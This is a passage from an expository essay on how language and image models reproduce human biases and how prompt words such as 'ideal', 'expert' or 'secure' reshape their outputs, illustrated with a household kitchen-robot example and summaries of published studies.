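People also favour the present state, often more than its merits justify. Psychologists call this status-quo bias. In classic experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students choices about things such as budgets, investments and jobs, and the students favoured an option more when it was presented as the current arrangement. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot put three of these choices to 756 people. After a simple conversation, the results agreed with earlier studies in two of the three. After a more complicated conversation, the results leaned towards a stronger bias, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case.

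*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that language models simulating participants reproduced people's status-quo bias on average, although the result depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt called for biased behaviour, the models exaggerated the bias and showed it where people had not. They also predicted individual people's choices poorly.

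There is more evidence on omission bias, a related tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas where acting would produce the better result but break a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants did.

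Cheung and colleagues replicated the finding in a second study with 490 participants. They also found that every model except GPT-4o was biased towards answering "no", while people were not. Rewording the question could therefore change these models' advice even when the physical action stayed the same.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test by reversing the default. In one scenario, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The friend either waits for your instruction or will go ahead unless you stop them. Anyone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second, and anyone who thinks it should live will do the reverse. Answering "no" both times means not intervening, although the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" both times as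 action bias.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

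A model that answered at random would answer "no" both times in 25% of cases and "yes" both times just as often. Seven of the eight models answered "no" both times much more often than "yes" both times. Only Gemini-2.0-Flash answered "yes" both times more often. Within each family the larger model was less biased, so more capable models may be less biased than these.

The percentages apply to hard cases, where the right answer is in dispute. Lee and colleagues kept 218 of 657 usable scenarios, choosing those in which a language model, prompted to reason from five different ethical theories, gave consistent but opposite answers under at least two of them. Omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones.

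In this test, answering "no" also always means choosing inaction. A model with the habit that Cheung and colleagues found, of answering "no" whatever the question, would therefore score high for omission bias even if it had no preference for defaults. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. Either way, someone who follows the advice ends up with the default.

Other results fit poorly with a general preference for inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking two models 1,000 times each for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a group of people to a single person. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers and leaving it in 30.7%, and o1-mini advised pulling it in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, but o1-mini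 did in 40.1% of its answers. The trolley problem is famous, so the usual answer may appear many times in a model's training data, and the model's advice on an unfamiliar question could be quite different.

Small changes in wording can also change models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Lee and colleagues reverse the default within each scenario, which guards against some of these problems but not against a tendency to answer "no".

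Direct measurements of status-quo bias are harder to interpret. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on questions with and without a feature that tends to bias people. The average shift was between 2.7 and 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That average combines status-quo bias with three other biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy, so the status-quo effect alone could be larger or close to zero. Prompts that warned against biased reasoning reduced accuracy on these questions by 4.4%.

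Predicting text is only one possible cause of these biases. Post-training that rewards caution could also produce a model that advises against acting. The experiments show that a designer who asks a language model what a robot should do may get an answer that depends on what would happen anyway, but they don't establish how much of that dependence comes from the training data.

### Copying biases from reports of human behaviour

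If text prediction contributes to the bias, a model should become more biased after reading that people are biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, using preferences between currencies and loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Loss aversion is a common explanation of status-quo bias, since most changes involve giving something up.

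In the first experiment, the models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchange one for one, and that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure payment in one of the currencies. When the sure payment was 10, it was worth the same as the lottery, so favouring one currency did not reduce the expected winnings, and 37.5% of the simulated participants followed the reported preference. When the sure payment was only 5, following the preference halved the expected winnings, and the share fell by more than half, to 17.0%.

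In the second experiment, the report was no longer evidence of a preference, because people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who wanted more money would. The models copied the choice about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred Tenits. A designer who infers a preference directly from the usual state of a kitchen makes a similar mistake.

To test loss aversion, the researchers used coin-toss lotteries in which the player could win \$6 or lose an amount that varied. They first told the models how most people had supposedly played. The standard measure of loss aversion is $\lambda$, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A player with a given $\lambda$ accepts a possible loss of up to $6/\lambda$ dollars. After reading about loss-averse people, Qwen had an average $\lambda$ of 1.74, which means refusing losses above about \$3.45. After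 reading about people who enjoyed the risk, it had an average of about 0.93, which means accepting a loss slightly larger than the gain. It made almost no difference whether the description covered 43 people or 10,583.

Real research papers had a similar effect, even though they describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's $\lambda$ was 1.09 without any paper. It rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a review that put the human average at 1.96, and was 1.04 after an abstract that put the average at 1.07. The effect was much smaller for Qwen, whose $\lambda$ was 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

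This conclusion is weakened by the instructions in the experiment with papers. The researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed the instructions had to draw on the paper somehow. The currency experiments had no such instruction, so they are better evidence of copying. In all the experiments, the researchers put the reports in the prompt. The many reports in the training data could plausibly have an effect too, but the researchers did not measure it.

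Cost limited the copying less clearly for loss aversion than for currencies. GPT-4o copied most when the possible loss was \$5, where refusing the lottery is slightly costly, and less when it was \$6, where refusing costs nothing. The researchers think the model was already slightly loss-averse, so its choice could go either way at \$5. In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered about all the lotteries together and copied the bias only at \$6. Presenting the choices together apparently made it easier for the model to detect when the bias was expensive.

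### Pictures and stories of the future

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) argues that a generative model's pictures can stay tied to the present even when the prompt asks for the future. Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E, through ChatGPT, for pictures of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. Schoolgirls had been central to the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests against Iran's compulsory hijab laws and wider restrictions on women. The pictures showed holographic tablets, drones and solar panels, but the girls still wore hijabs.

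ChatGPT expands short requests before the image generator draws anything, and the hijabs were already in the expanded text. One version described hijabs with interactive displays, adding new technology without changing the politics.

The arithmetic of the ten-year example also applies to features of a society, and it may be part of the explanation. Suppose a school has ten features, each with a 70% chance of being the same in 2040, and they change independently. On average three will change, but the most probable single outcome, with a chance of $0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$, is that none do. A generator that draws the most likely version of each feature will therefore show the school unchanged. This account explains the gadgets only if we also assume that pictures with a future date usually contain them, so that a drone is the typical choice once the prompt mentions 2040.

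Fazelpour and Magnani mention other possible causes, including stories about Iran in the training data, the preferences of the people who tuned the model, and safeguards that treat technological change as more neutral than political change. They describe their trial as an informal test, not an audit, and don't count how often the pattern occurs. Their larger claim is that repeated exposure to such pictures can make political change seem less achievable and erode hope. They support this with earlier psychological research, such as findings that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, but they did not test whether the pictures affect anybody. The harm they describe could occur even if the forecast is correct. The laws might well be the same in 2040, but the pictures would still leave out the future the protesters were asking for.

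Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, offers a way to measure what a model produces by default. An evaluator chooses the features that matter and gives every possible text $y$ a score $\alpha(y)$ between 0 and 1 for each one. The model's default for a prompt $x$ is the average score over everything it might write:

$$\langle \alpha \rangle (x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\alpha(y)$$

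In practice, an evaluator estimates this from a sample. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for short, realistic love stories about a nurse, about 200 for each version of the prompt, and had three other language models score them. With the plain prompt, the default was 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0.00 for a same-sex couple. Starting the story with "the nurse and his partner" raised the male score to 0.87 and the same-sex score to 0.20, but some stories still made the nurse a woman by introducing a new male character as her partner.

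This measurement concerns nurses in love stories rather than the future, but the same method would work for pictures of a school in 2040, scored on the girls' clothes, the building and whether boys attend too. An average score of 0.5 could mean that every picture is a compromise or that half show one extreme and half the other, so Rios-Sialer also measures how far individual texts lie from the average. He accepts that uniform output is sometimes desirable, as when a model never produces abuse.

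Neither study asked the people concerned what future they wanted. In a direct comparison, residents would describe or rank futures for their own school or street before seeing any generated pictures, and researchers would then score the residents' futures and the generated ones on the same features. That would show whether the default differs from what people want. The distance between the default and the present can't show this, because some residents may want very little to change.

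### A test for status-quo bias in a goal

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general check for this kind of bias while discussing whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by medical means. They suggested asking anyone who objects to increasing a quantity whether decreasing it would be good. Someone who objects to both must believe that the present level is about the best available, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present one.

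A robot that matches recorded proportions fails this test by design, since any departure from them raises its divergence. If it cut breakages from 10% of mornings to 5%, with dishes making up the difference, the divergence would be 0.017 nats. If breakages rose to 15% instead, it would be 0.013. The robot's rule penalises both changes, and it penalises halving the breakages more. Anyone defending this goal would have to explain why breakages should happen on 10% of mornings.

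The reversal test detects only attachment to the current level, so a robot that maximises likelihood passes it without having a better goal. The robot consistently prefers the wrong outcome, because it gains whenever dirty dishes replace a clean kitchen and loses whenever the reverse happens.

Designers can adapt the test to video models by reversing the starting state, much as Lee and colleagues reverse the default. In the kitchen example, the most likely video ends with dishes if it starts with dishes, and with a clean kitchen if it starts with one. A goal taken from the most likely continuation therefore depends on the robot's first camera image, even though the residents want the same kitchen either way.

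Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the present level can sometimes meet the challenge. One good answer is that the present level reflects knowledge. Natural selection has tuned many features of the human body, so a change in either direction may do harm for reasons nobody has yet discovered. Household habits can reflect such knowledge too. Someone may leave a pan to soak overnight because scrubbing it straight away would ruin the coating. This defence works only if some process adjusted the habit to suit the people who have it, in conditions that still apply. It is weak for the dishes as a whole, because people left them when washing up meant an hour of their own work, and the robot can now do that work.

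Another good answer is that people have made plans around the way things are, and a better arrangement may not be worth the disruption. To separate this reason from bias, Bostrom and Ord add a second step, the double reversal test. Suppose a new baby would cut the share of mornings when the kitchen is clean from 30% to 10%, and the residents have the robot do just enough washing up to keep it at 30%. A year later the baby sleeps through the night, and with the robot's help the kitchen would now be clean on 50% of mornings. The residents could tell the robot to do less and return to 30%, but that would now be the change, so the disruption it would cause is a reason to keep the 50%. If they would keep it, they have good reason to think that raising the figure would have been worthwhile in the first place, unless the original change would have been disruptive enough to outweigh the benefit.

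Log-probability is a poor measure of how hard a change is to adjust to. A robot in the kitchen at night might trouble the residents for a week or two, until they got used to it, and they would then enjoy clean mornings for years. But a robot that maximises likelihood scores 0.69 nats lower for each clean morning than for a morning with dirty dishes, and this penalty is the same on the thousandth morning as on the first.

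## Conditioning on words such as "ideal" or "expert"

The residents' simplest remedy for a target full of dirty dishes is to ask for something better. They could prompt the model for an *ideal* kitchen on the morning after dinner, not just any kitchen. The extra word is one more condition, so Bayes' rule gives its effect:

$$p(x \mid \text{word}) \propto p(\text{word} \mid x)\; p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the base rate of outcome $x$, and $p(\text{word} \mid x)$ is how often writers use the word when they describe a scene with that outcome. The formula for a goal distribution had the same form, but its first factor was the probability that an outcome satisfies the goal. Prompting with "ideal" replaces that probability with how often writers use the word "ideal" for the outcome. This helps only to the extent that writers used the word more for the outcomes that the residents want, and the base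 rate stays in the formula whichever word is used.

Suppose writers use "ideal" for 4% of clean kitchens, 2% of kitchens with dishes in the sink and 1% of kitchens with something broken. These figures are invented too. Some of the uses for a full sink would be jokes, and others would be phrases like "less than ideal". Multiplying by the base rates of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 gives 0.012, 0.012 and 0.001. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the new target is 48% clean, 48% dishes and 4% broken.

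The writers in this example favoured clean kitchens, but only enough to cancel the base rate. For any two outcomes, the odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{clean} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{dishes} \mid \text{word})} = \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{clean})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{dishes})} \times \frac{p(\text{clean})}{p(\text{dishes})} = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

For a clean kitchen to become nine times as likely as dishes, writers would have to use "ideal" 18 times as often for the clean kitchen as for the dishes. The word's rarity makes no difference, so usage rates of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1% would give the same target as any others in the same proportions.

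With the new target, a likelihood-maximising robot switches to the careful policy A, which scores −0.73 against −1.23 for the clumsy policy B, because a clean morning no longer scores worse than a morning with dishes. A matching robot still picks B, which has a divergence of 0.28 against 0.41 for A, because the target is still a mixture of outcomes and A is too reliable to produce that mixture.

### The kitchen that people call ideal

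That calculation assumes writers are equally likely to call any clean kitchen "ideal", which is probably wrong. People tend to mention what is unusual about a picture, as the captions for pictures of female mechanics showed, and a clean worktop with a kettle and a drying rack isn't unusual. The word "ideal" is more likely to appear in an advertisement showing a kitchen with bare surfaces and a bowl of lemons.

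Suppose the kitchen is clean and usable on 28% of mornings, and clean but arranged like a showroom on 2%. The residents want the usable kitchen because they intend to make breakfast. Writers call 60% of the showroom kitchens "ideal" and hardly ever use the word for other kitchens.

| Outcome | Share of records | Share called "ideal" | Target with "ideal" | Target with "ideal" and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
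| Clean and usable | 28% | 2% | 23% | 0.05% |
| Clean, like a showroom | 2% | 60% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Dishes in the sink | 60% | 1% | 25% | 0.01% |
| Something broken | 10% | 0.5% | 2% | under 0.001% |

Conditioning on the word raises the share of clean kitchens from 30% to 73%, but it makes usable kitchens slightly rarer than they were in the records. Anyone who checked only for cleanliness would miss the second change. A robot that pursued this target would clear away the kettle, the toaster and tomorrow's bread on many nights.

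The last column shows the effect of guidance, which raises the influence of a prompt above what plain conditioning gives it. Diffusion models commonly use it. At each step of cleaning up the picture, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference between them. Approximately, this samples from

$$p_g(x \mid \text{word}) \propto p(x)\; p(\text{word} \mid x)^{g}$$

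where $g = 1$ is plain conditioning. The table uses $g = 3$, which cubes the usage rates and leaves the base rates alone. The odds of a showroom against a usable kitchen rise from about 2 to 1 to more than 1,900 to 1.

A user can get a similar effect without changing any settings by asking for an "ideal, perfect, immaculate" kitchen. If writers use the three words independently and at the same rates, the probability of all three appearing together is the cube of the probability of one.

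Guidance can also help. Cubing the earlier usage rates of 4%, 2% and 1% gives a target of 80% clean, 20% dishes and 0.4% broken, which is much better than the even split. A low temperature couldn't have done that, because it exaggerates whatever is already ahead, and clean kitchens and dishes were tied. The two cases differ in which outcome writers most often call "ideal". As $g$ grows, the target moves all its probability to that outcome, however rare it is, so a stronger prompt gives more of what writers describe with the word, whether or not the residents want it.

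Strong guidance also discards useful evidence. Only 2% of recorded kitchens look like showrooms, which suggests that few people want such a kitchen, since people arrange their homes partly to suit themselves. Raising $g$ gives this base rate less weight.

### Average, ideal and first-number answers

In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4's answers drift from the average towards the ideal. They asked it about 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One prompt asked for the average and another for the ideal, as points of comparison for a third, which asked for the first number that came to mind and added that there was no correct answer. They ran each prompt ten times.

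The third prompt is based on studies of people. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe proposed in 2017 that people's sense of what is normal combines what is common with what is good. Bear and other colleagues later applied the same idea to which possibilities come to mind. If a language model's answers also lean towards the ideal when the prompt doesn't ask for it, its plain predictions would be a better source of goals than if they reflected base rates alone.

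| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of TV in a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Dollars to cheat on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Parking tickets in a year | 2.05 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Servings of carbohydrates in a day | 4.57 | 139.5 | 3.45 |

Asking for the ideal mostly worked. GPT-4's ideals included less television, a little more sleep, and no lies, drunk driving or parking tickets, and few people would object to those. But its ideal for carbohydrates was 139.5 servings a day, which is far too many. A common dietary recommendation is 130 grams, and GPT-4 answered 130 at temperature zero. It probably reproduced a number that often appears near the words in the question, even though the question asked for servings. The zeros are also flawed as goals because they don't account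 for what people would have to give up to reach them, such as driving in order to avoid all parking tickets.

The evidence for an unprompted lean towards the ideal is much weaker. In 24 of the 36 categories with usable answers, the first number fell on the same side of the average as the ideal did. If both sides were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur 3.3% of the time. (Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction as well would double that to about 6.5%.)

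A simpler explanation seems to be that GPT-4 tended to answer this prompt with a small number whatever the question, just as GPT-4o gave 42 when asked for a random number. In 25 of the 36 categories, including cups of coffee and daily calories, the first number averaged between 2.4 and 3.8. At temperature zero, every answer lay between 2 and 4. The ideal was lower than the average in 30 categories and exactly 0 in 19, so a small number would usually fall on the ideal side of the average by chance.

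A program that always answered 3 would land on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 36 categories, two more than GPT-4 did. It would land on the same side as GPT-4's answer in 34. The six categories in which the ideal was higher than the average fit well with the explanation that GPT-4's answers are drawn towards 3. Its first number moved towards the ideal for coffee and laundry, where the average was about 2, but away from it for exercise, sleep, carbohydrates, and fruit and vegetables, where the average was above 4.

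### An invented hobby and a larger test

In another experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues tried to rule out existing associations by inventing a hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, centred on 45, each with a grade. In one version doctors recommended the hobby and long hours had the best grades, while in the other it was dangerous and short hours had the best grades. The model reported the average accurately in both versions, but the first number it gave shifted towards the end with the good grades.

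A tendency toward small numbers can't explain this shift, because its direction changes with the grades. But the prompt stated that doctors wanted people to glub as much as possible, and a model could reasonably treat that as a hint about the kind of answer to give. The experiment therefore shows only that a value stated in the prompt can move an answer away from the average, not that ordinary predictions contain people's values.

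The published version of the research, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), goes much further. Sivaprasad and colleagues covered 500 concepts in ten domains and dropped the request for a first number, asking simply how many hours of television a person watches in a day. They set aside 10 concepts for which the prompts failed and 46 whose average and ideal were the same. In 304 of the remaining 444, GPT-4's answer fell on the ideal side of the average, which is far too many for luck. They also tested several models before and after instruction tuning:

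| Model | On the ideal side before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The share rises with model size within each family, and tuning raises it further in every row. But most of the models leaned this way before tuning, so tuning can't be the only cause. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the research, Sivaprasad and colleagues list the origin of these ideals as an open question. They also report that some of the lean remained under prompts designed to remove it.

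The new wording removes the most likely cause of all the threes, but the test still counts only whether an answer falls above or below the average. If most ideals are again lower than the averages, any tendency to answer low would produce the same result. A model could answer low just by describing the typical person accurately. Suppose nine people swear 10 times a day and a tenth person swears 710 times. The average is 80, but the typical person swears 10 times, so a model that gave the typical number would appear to lean towards an ideal of 0. Separate results for the concepts whose ideal is *higher* than the average would help to distinguish this from a real tendency towards the ideal.

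Sivaprasad and colleagues also conclude that the model's values don't match people's, because the size of the lean had a correlation of only −0.02 with the size of the lean in human answers. They measure the lean as

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{(\text{average} - \text{answer}) \times \text{sign}(\text{average} - \text{ideal})}{|\text{average} - \text{ideal}|}$$

$\hat\alpha$ is 0 for an answer at the average and 1 for an answer at the ideal. For the answer of 3.7 calories it is about 6, so that answer went far past the ideal. Because $\hat\alpha$ measures how far answers move, not where the ideals lie, a person and a model with identical ideals could still have different values of $\hat\alpha$. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that their ideals conflict.

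Answers that lean towards an ideal can have bad consequences. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of a doctor who had to decide, from four symptoms, how many weeks a patient needed before discharge. In 26 of 35 cases, its answer fell on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average recovery time, and in 30 of the 35 the ideal was shorter than the average. The low-number objection applies here too, but the example shows why a forecast shouldn't lean towards what people hope for. Everyone wants a patient to recover in two weeks, but if recovery will take four, sending the patient home after two is dangerous.

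A lean towards the ideal could also affect prompts that ask for a "typical" or "good" example. GPT-4 rated six descriptions of each of eight things, such as a teacher, a hospital or a salad, for how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. The prototype rating fell on the ideal side of the average rating in 39 of 46 cases. But in six of the eight categories the mean prototype rating was higher than both other means, so GPT-4 may simply have given higher ratings for prototypicality. One of the three questions used to measure prototypicality also asked whether the description was a "good example", which invites a judgement of quality.

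### Words of praise in image prompts

Positive words in an image prompt can add features that the user didn't ask for. Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures from each of ten descriptions of people. "An attractive person" produced faces close to what they call the "White ideal", with features such as blue eyes, pale skin or long, straight hair. Every couple in the pictures for "a happy couple" and "a happy family" appeared to be a man and a woman.

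"Attractive" seems to behave like "ideal" in the showroom example. A person who uses the word may be thinking of a pleasant face and have no view about skin colour. The generator draws the kind of face that usually has that label, including features that only happen to correlate with it. Guidance strengthens all the features associated with the label.

It is less clear that "happy" caused the pattern in the couples and families. The love stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about nurses were nearly all about different-sex couples, even though the prompt contained no word of praise. Comparing pictures of "a happy family" with pictures of "a family" would show what the adjective adds.

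Words can also fail to have any effect. Bianchi and colleagues report that some prompts produced images of poverty that nobody had requested, and that adding "wealthy" could fail to remove them. A strong base rate alone is a poor explanation for this. Suppose 99% of the training pictures that fit the rest of the prompt show poverty, and that caption writers use "wealthy" for 20% of the scenes of wealth and 0.1% of the scenes of poverty. The odds in favour of wealth are then

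$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 2$$

A model that conditioned correctly would draw a wealthy scene two times out of three, and with guidance it would do so almost every time. A generator that keeps drawing poverty has probably not learned how the words combine, perhaps because few captions in its training data contained them together. This is an error of generation, but a generator that had learned its captions perfectly would still draw the same faces for "attractive".

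Bianchi and colleagues mostly describe these pictures and show random samples of them, so their results establish that the patterns exist but not how common they are across prompts. The pictures also come from an early generator. Choi and colleagues audited newer generators but didn't vary words of praise, so their audit can't show whether "attractive" still has the same effect.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

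"Expert" looks more promising than "ideal", because experts are right more often than other people. Suppose a fifth of the people who write about a subject are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 50% of the time. A model that imitates all of them is right $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$ of the time. A prompt that made the model imitate only the experts would raise this to 90%.

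A prompt can select only text that somebody has associated with expertise, and people who know little may also claim to be experts. Suppose experts wrote 20% of the text, and its overall accuracy is 58%. If the label "expert" goes with experts' writing three times as often as with other people's, selecting text with that label raises the experts' share to 43% and accuracy to 67%. If both groups claim expertise equally often, selecting by the label changes neither figure.

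Users have long started prompts with lines such as "You are an expert in biology". *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps, using nine openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions in total. The tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions from subjects such as law, chemistry and history. Some prompts named one expert for a whole task. Others matched the expert to each question at one of three levels of specificity, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

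The expert prompts maintained or improved performance on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but clear gains were less common. Llama-3.1-70B did best with experts fitted to the question. None of them made it significantly worse on any task, and those at the middle level of specialisation improved it on 37%. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

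Describing more expertise in the prompt did not reliably improve the answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ranked prompts by how well they should work, placing a graduate above a person with only primary schooling, for example, and an expert in the right field above one in the wrong field. They then compared this ranking with the models' actual scores. Education, specialisation and a matching field sometimes helped, but the effects were often inconsistent or too small to matter.

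Irrelevant details lowered performance more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and in the worst cases performance fell by almost 30 percentage points. In the Bayes account, such a detail should have no effect. People whose favourite colour is green presumably solve equations as well as anyone else, so $p(\text{detail} \mid x)$ is the same for right and wrong answers and cancels out. A large drop means that the model isn't behaving like an accurate conditional distribution.

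Two features of the test may exaggerate these drops. The researchers recorded the result for the worst name or colour, and the worst of several results will usually look bad even if the differences are small. A program also extracted each final answer by searching for set patterns of text, so a prompt that changed the format of the answers could have lowered the score without making the reasoning worse. Neither seems likely to explain a 30-point fall on its own. The researchers tried several ways to make models less sensitive to such details, but these worked only for the largest and most capable models.

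Post-training may explain why "expert" adds so little. All nine models had gone through instruction tuning, which generally rewards correct answers no matter who asks, so they may already have had much of what the word could add. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that a good model should be competent without being told to act like an expert. The Bayes account applies most directly to models without this tuning, which might respond quite differently.

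Every question in the test also had a correct answer that didn't depend on anybody's preferences, whereas the right goal for the kitchen depends on what its residents want. An expert cleaner knows how to get burnt milk off a pan but not whether the residents would like it done at three in the morning. Even if conditioning on "expert" reliably improved a model's knowledge of kitchens, it could still lead the model to aim for restaurant standards, which these residents never asked for.

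### Asking for secure code

A developer who asks a language model to write a login page can add that the code should be secure. "Secure" is also a word of praise, but whether code is secure is much less a matter of taste. One common weakness, SQL injection, occurs when a program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. An attacker can then type part of a command instead of a name and read or delete other people's data. A tester can check for this weakness by trying the attack.

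The same formula applies. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 40% of the comparable programs in the training data are safe from this attack. Their descriptions contain the word "secure" 6% of the time, and those of the unsafe programs 2% of the time, because some programmers were mistaken about their own work. Conditioning on "secure" then raises the safe share to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.06}{0.4 \times 0.06 + 0.6 \times 0.02} \approx 67\%$$

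The standard defence against SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. If the phrase "parameterised query" accompanies 30% of the safe programs and 0.5% of the unsafe ones, asking for one by name gives a 98% chance of a safe program. Programmers are much less likely to be wrong about whether a program contains a parameterised query than about whether it is secure.

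Words with a checkable meaning, such as "secure", may work better than "ideal". If somebody breaks into a program described as secure, its author learns that the description was wrong and may correct it, but nobody can prove that a caption writer was wrong to call a kitchen ideal. Developers can also attack the code that a model writes and use the results in post-training, so that what "secure" means to the model depends partly on tests and not only on how people have used the word. A user who doubts that the code is secure can have somebody test it before relying on it.

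Even a word that can be checked, such as "secure", can leave out something the user wants. A login page that rejects every user is secure but useless. Suppose that without a request for secure code, 60 of 100 generated programs work and 30 of those are vulnerable. With the request, 45 of 100 work and 12 of those are vulnerable. The share of working programs that are vulnerable falls from 50% to 27%, but the number that both work and resist attack rises only from 30 to 33. A fair measure of the request therefore has to count the programs that stopped working as well as the attacks that failed.

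The residents could do the same in the kitchen and ask for an "empty sink". Suppose writers mention an empty sink for 3% of clean kitchens, whether usable or like a showroom, 1% of kitchens with something broken, and 0.01% of kitchens with dishes in the sink.

| Prompt | Usable | Showroom | Dishes | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added word | 28% | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| "Ideal" | 23% | 50% | 25% | 2% |
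| "Empty sink" | 84% | 6% | 0.6% | 10% |
| "Empty sink" with guidance, $g = 3$ | 92% | 7% | under 0.001% | 1% |

"Empty sink" describes usable and showroom kitchens equally well, so usable ones remain 14 times as common as showroom ones, as they are in the records. Guidance doesn't change that ratio because it multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. Adding the phrase therefore removes the dishes but still leaves usable kitchens more likely, which in this case is what the residents want.

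But the share of breakages in the target is still 10%, the same as without any added word, because a sink can be empty with a broken bowl on the floor. Guidance lowers the share to 1% only because of the assumption that people who write about a breakage are less likely to mention the sink. The residents could add "nothing broken" to the prompt, and then "the kettle where we left it". Each phrase would help, but they would have to think of every requirement in advance, and they took the goal from a model in large part to avoid that work.

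## Conditioning on recorded success

The residents could keep a record instead of thinking up phrases for a prompt. Each evening somebody notes what the household did about the dishes, and each morning somebody notes whether the kitchen was clean. They could then ask the model what people did on the evenings that were followed by a clean kitchen.

A word such as "ideal" appears only where a writer chose to use it, whereas every attempt has a recorded result that depends on how the attempt turned out. When the model is conditioned on a recorded result, its answer also describes actions instead of a kitchen.

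In a situation $s$, let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the people in the records took action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ the chance of success after that action, and $V(s)$ the average chance of success. The success-conditioned policy takes each action as often as people took it in the attempts that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

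The base rate is still in the formula, as $\pi_0$, but the actual chance of success has replaced the writers' use of a word.

Suppose the kitchen figures (clean 0.30, dishes 0.60, broken 0.10) arise from three habits:

| What people did after dinner | Share of evenings | Clean next morning | Something broken | Share of evenings that ended well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washed up carefully | 20% | 90% | 2% | 60% |
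| Washed up in a hurry | 20% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Left the dishes | 60% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

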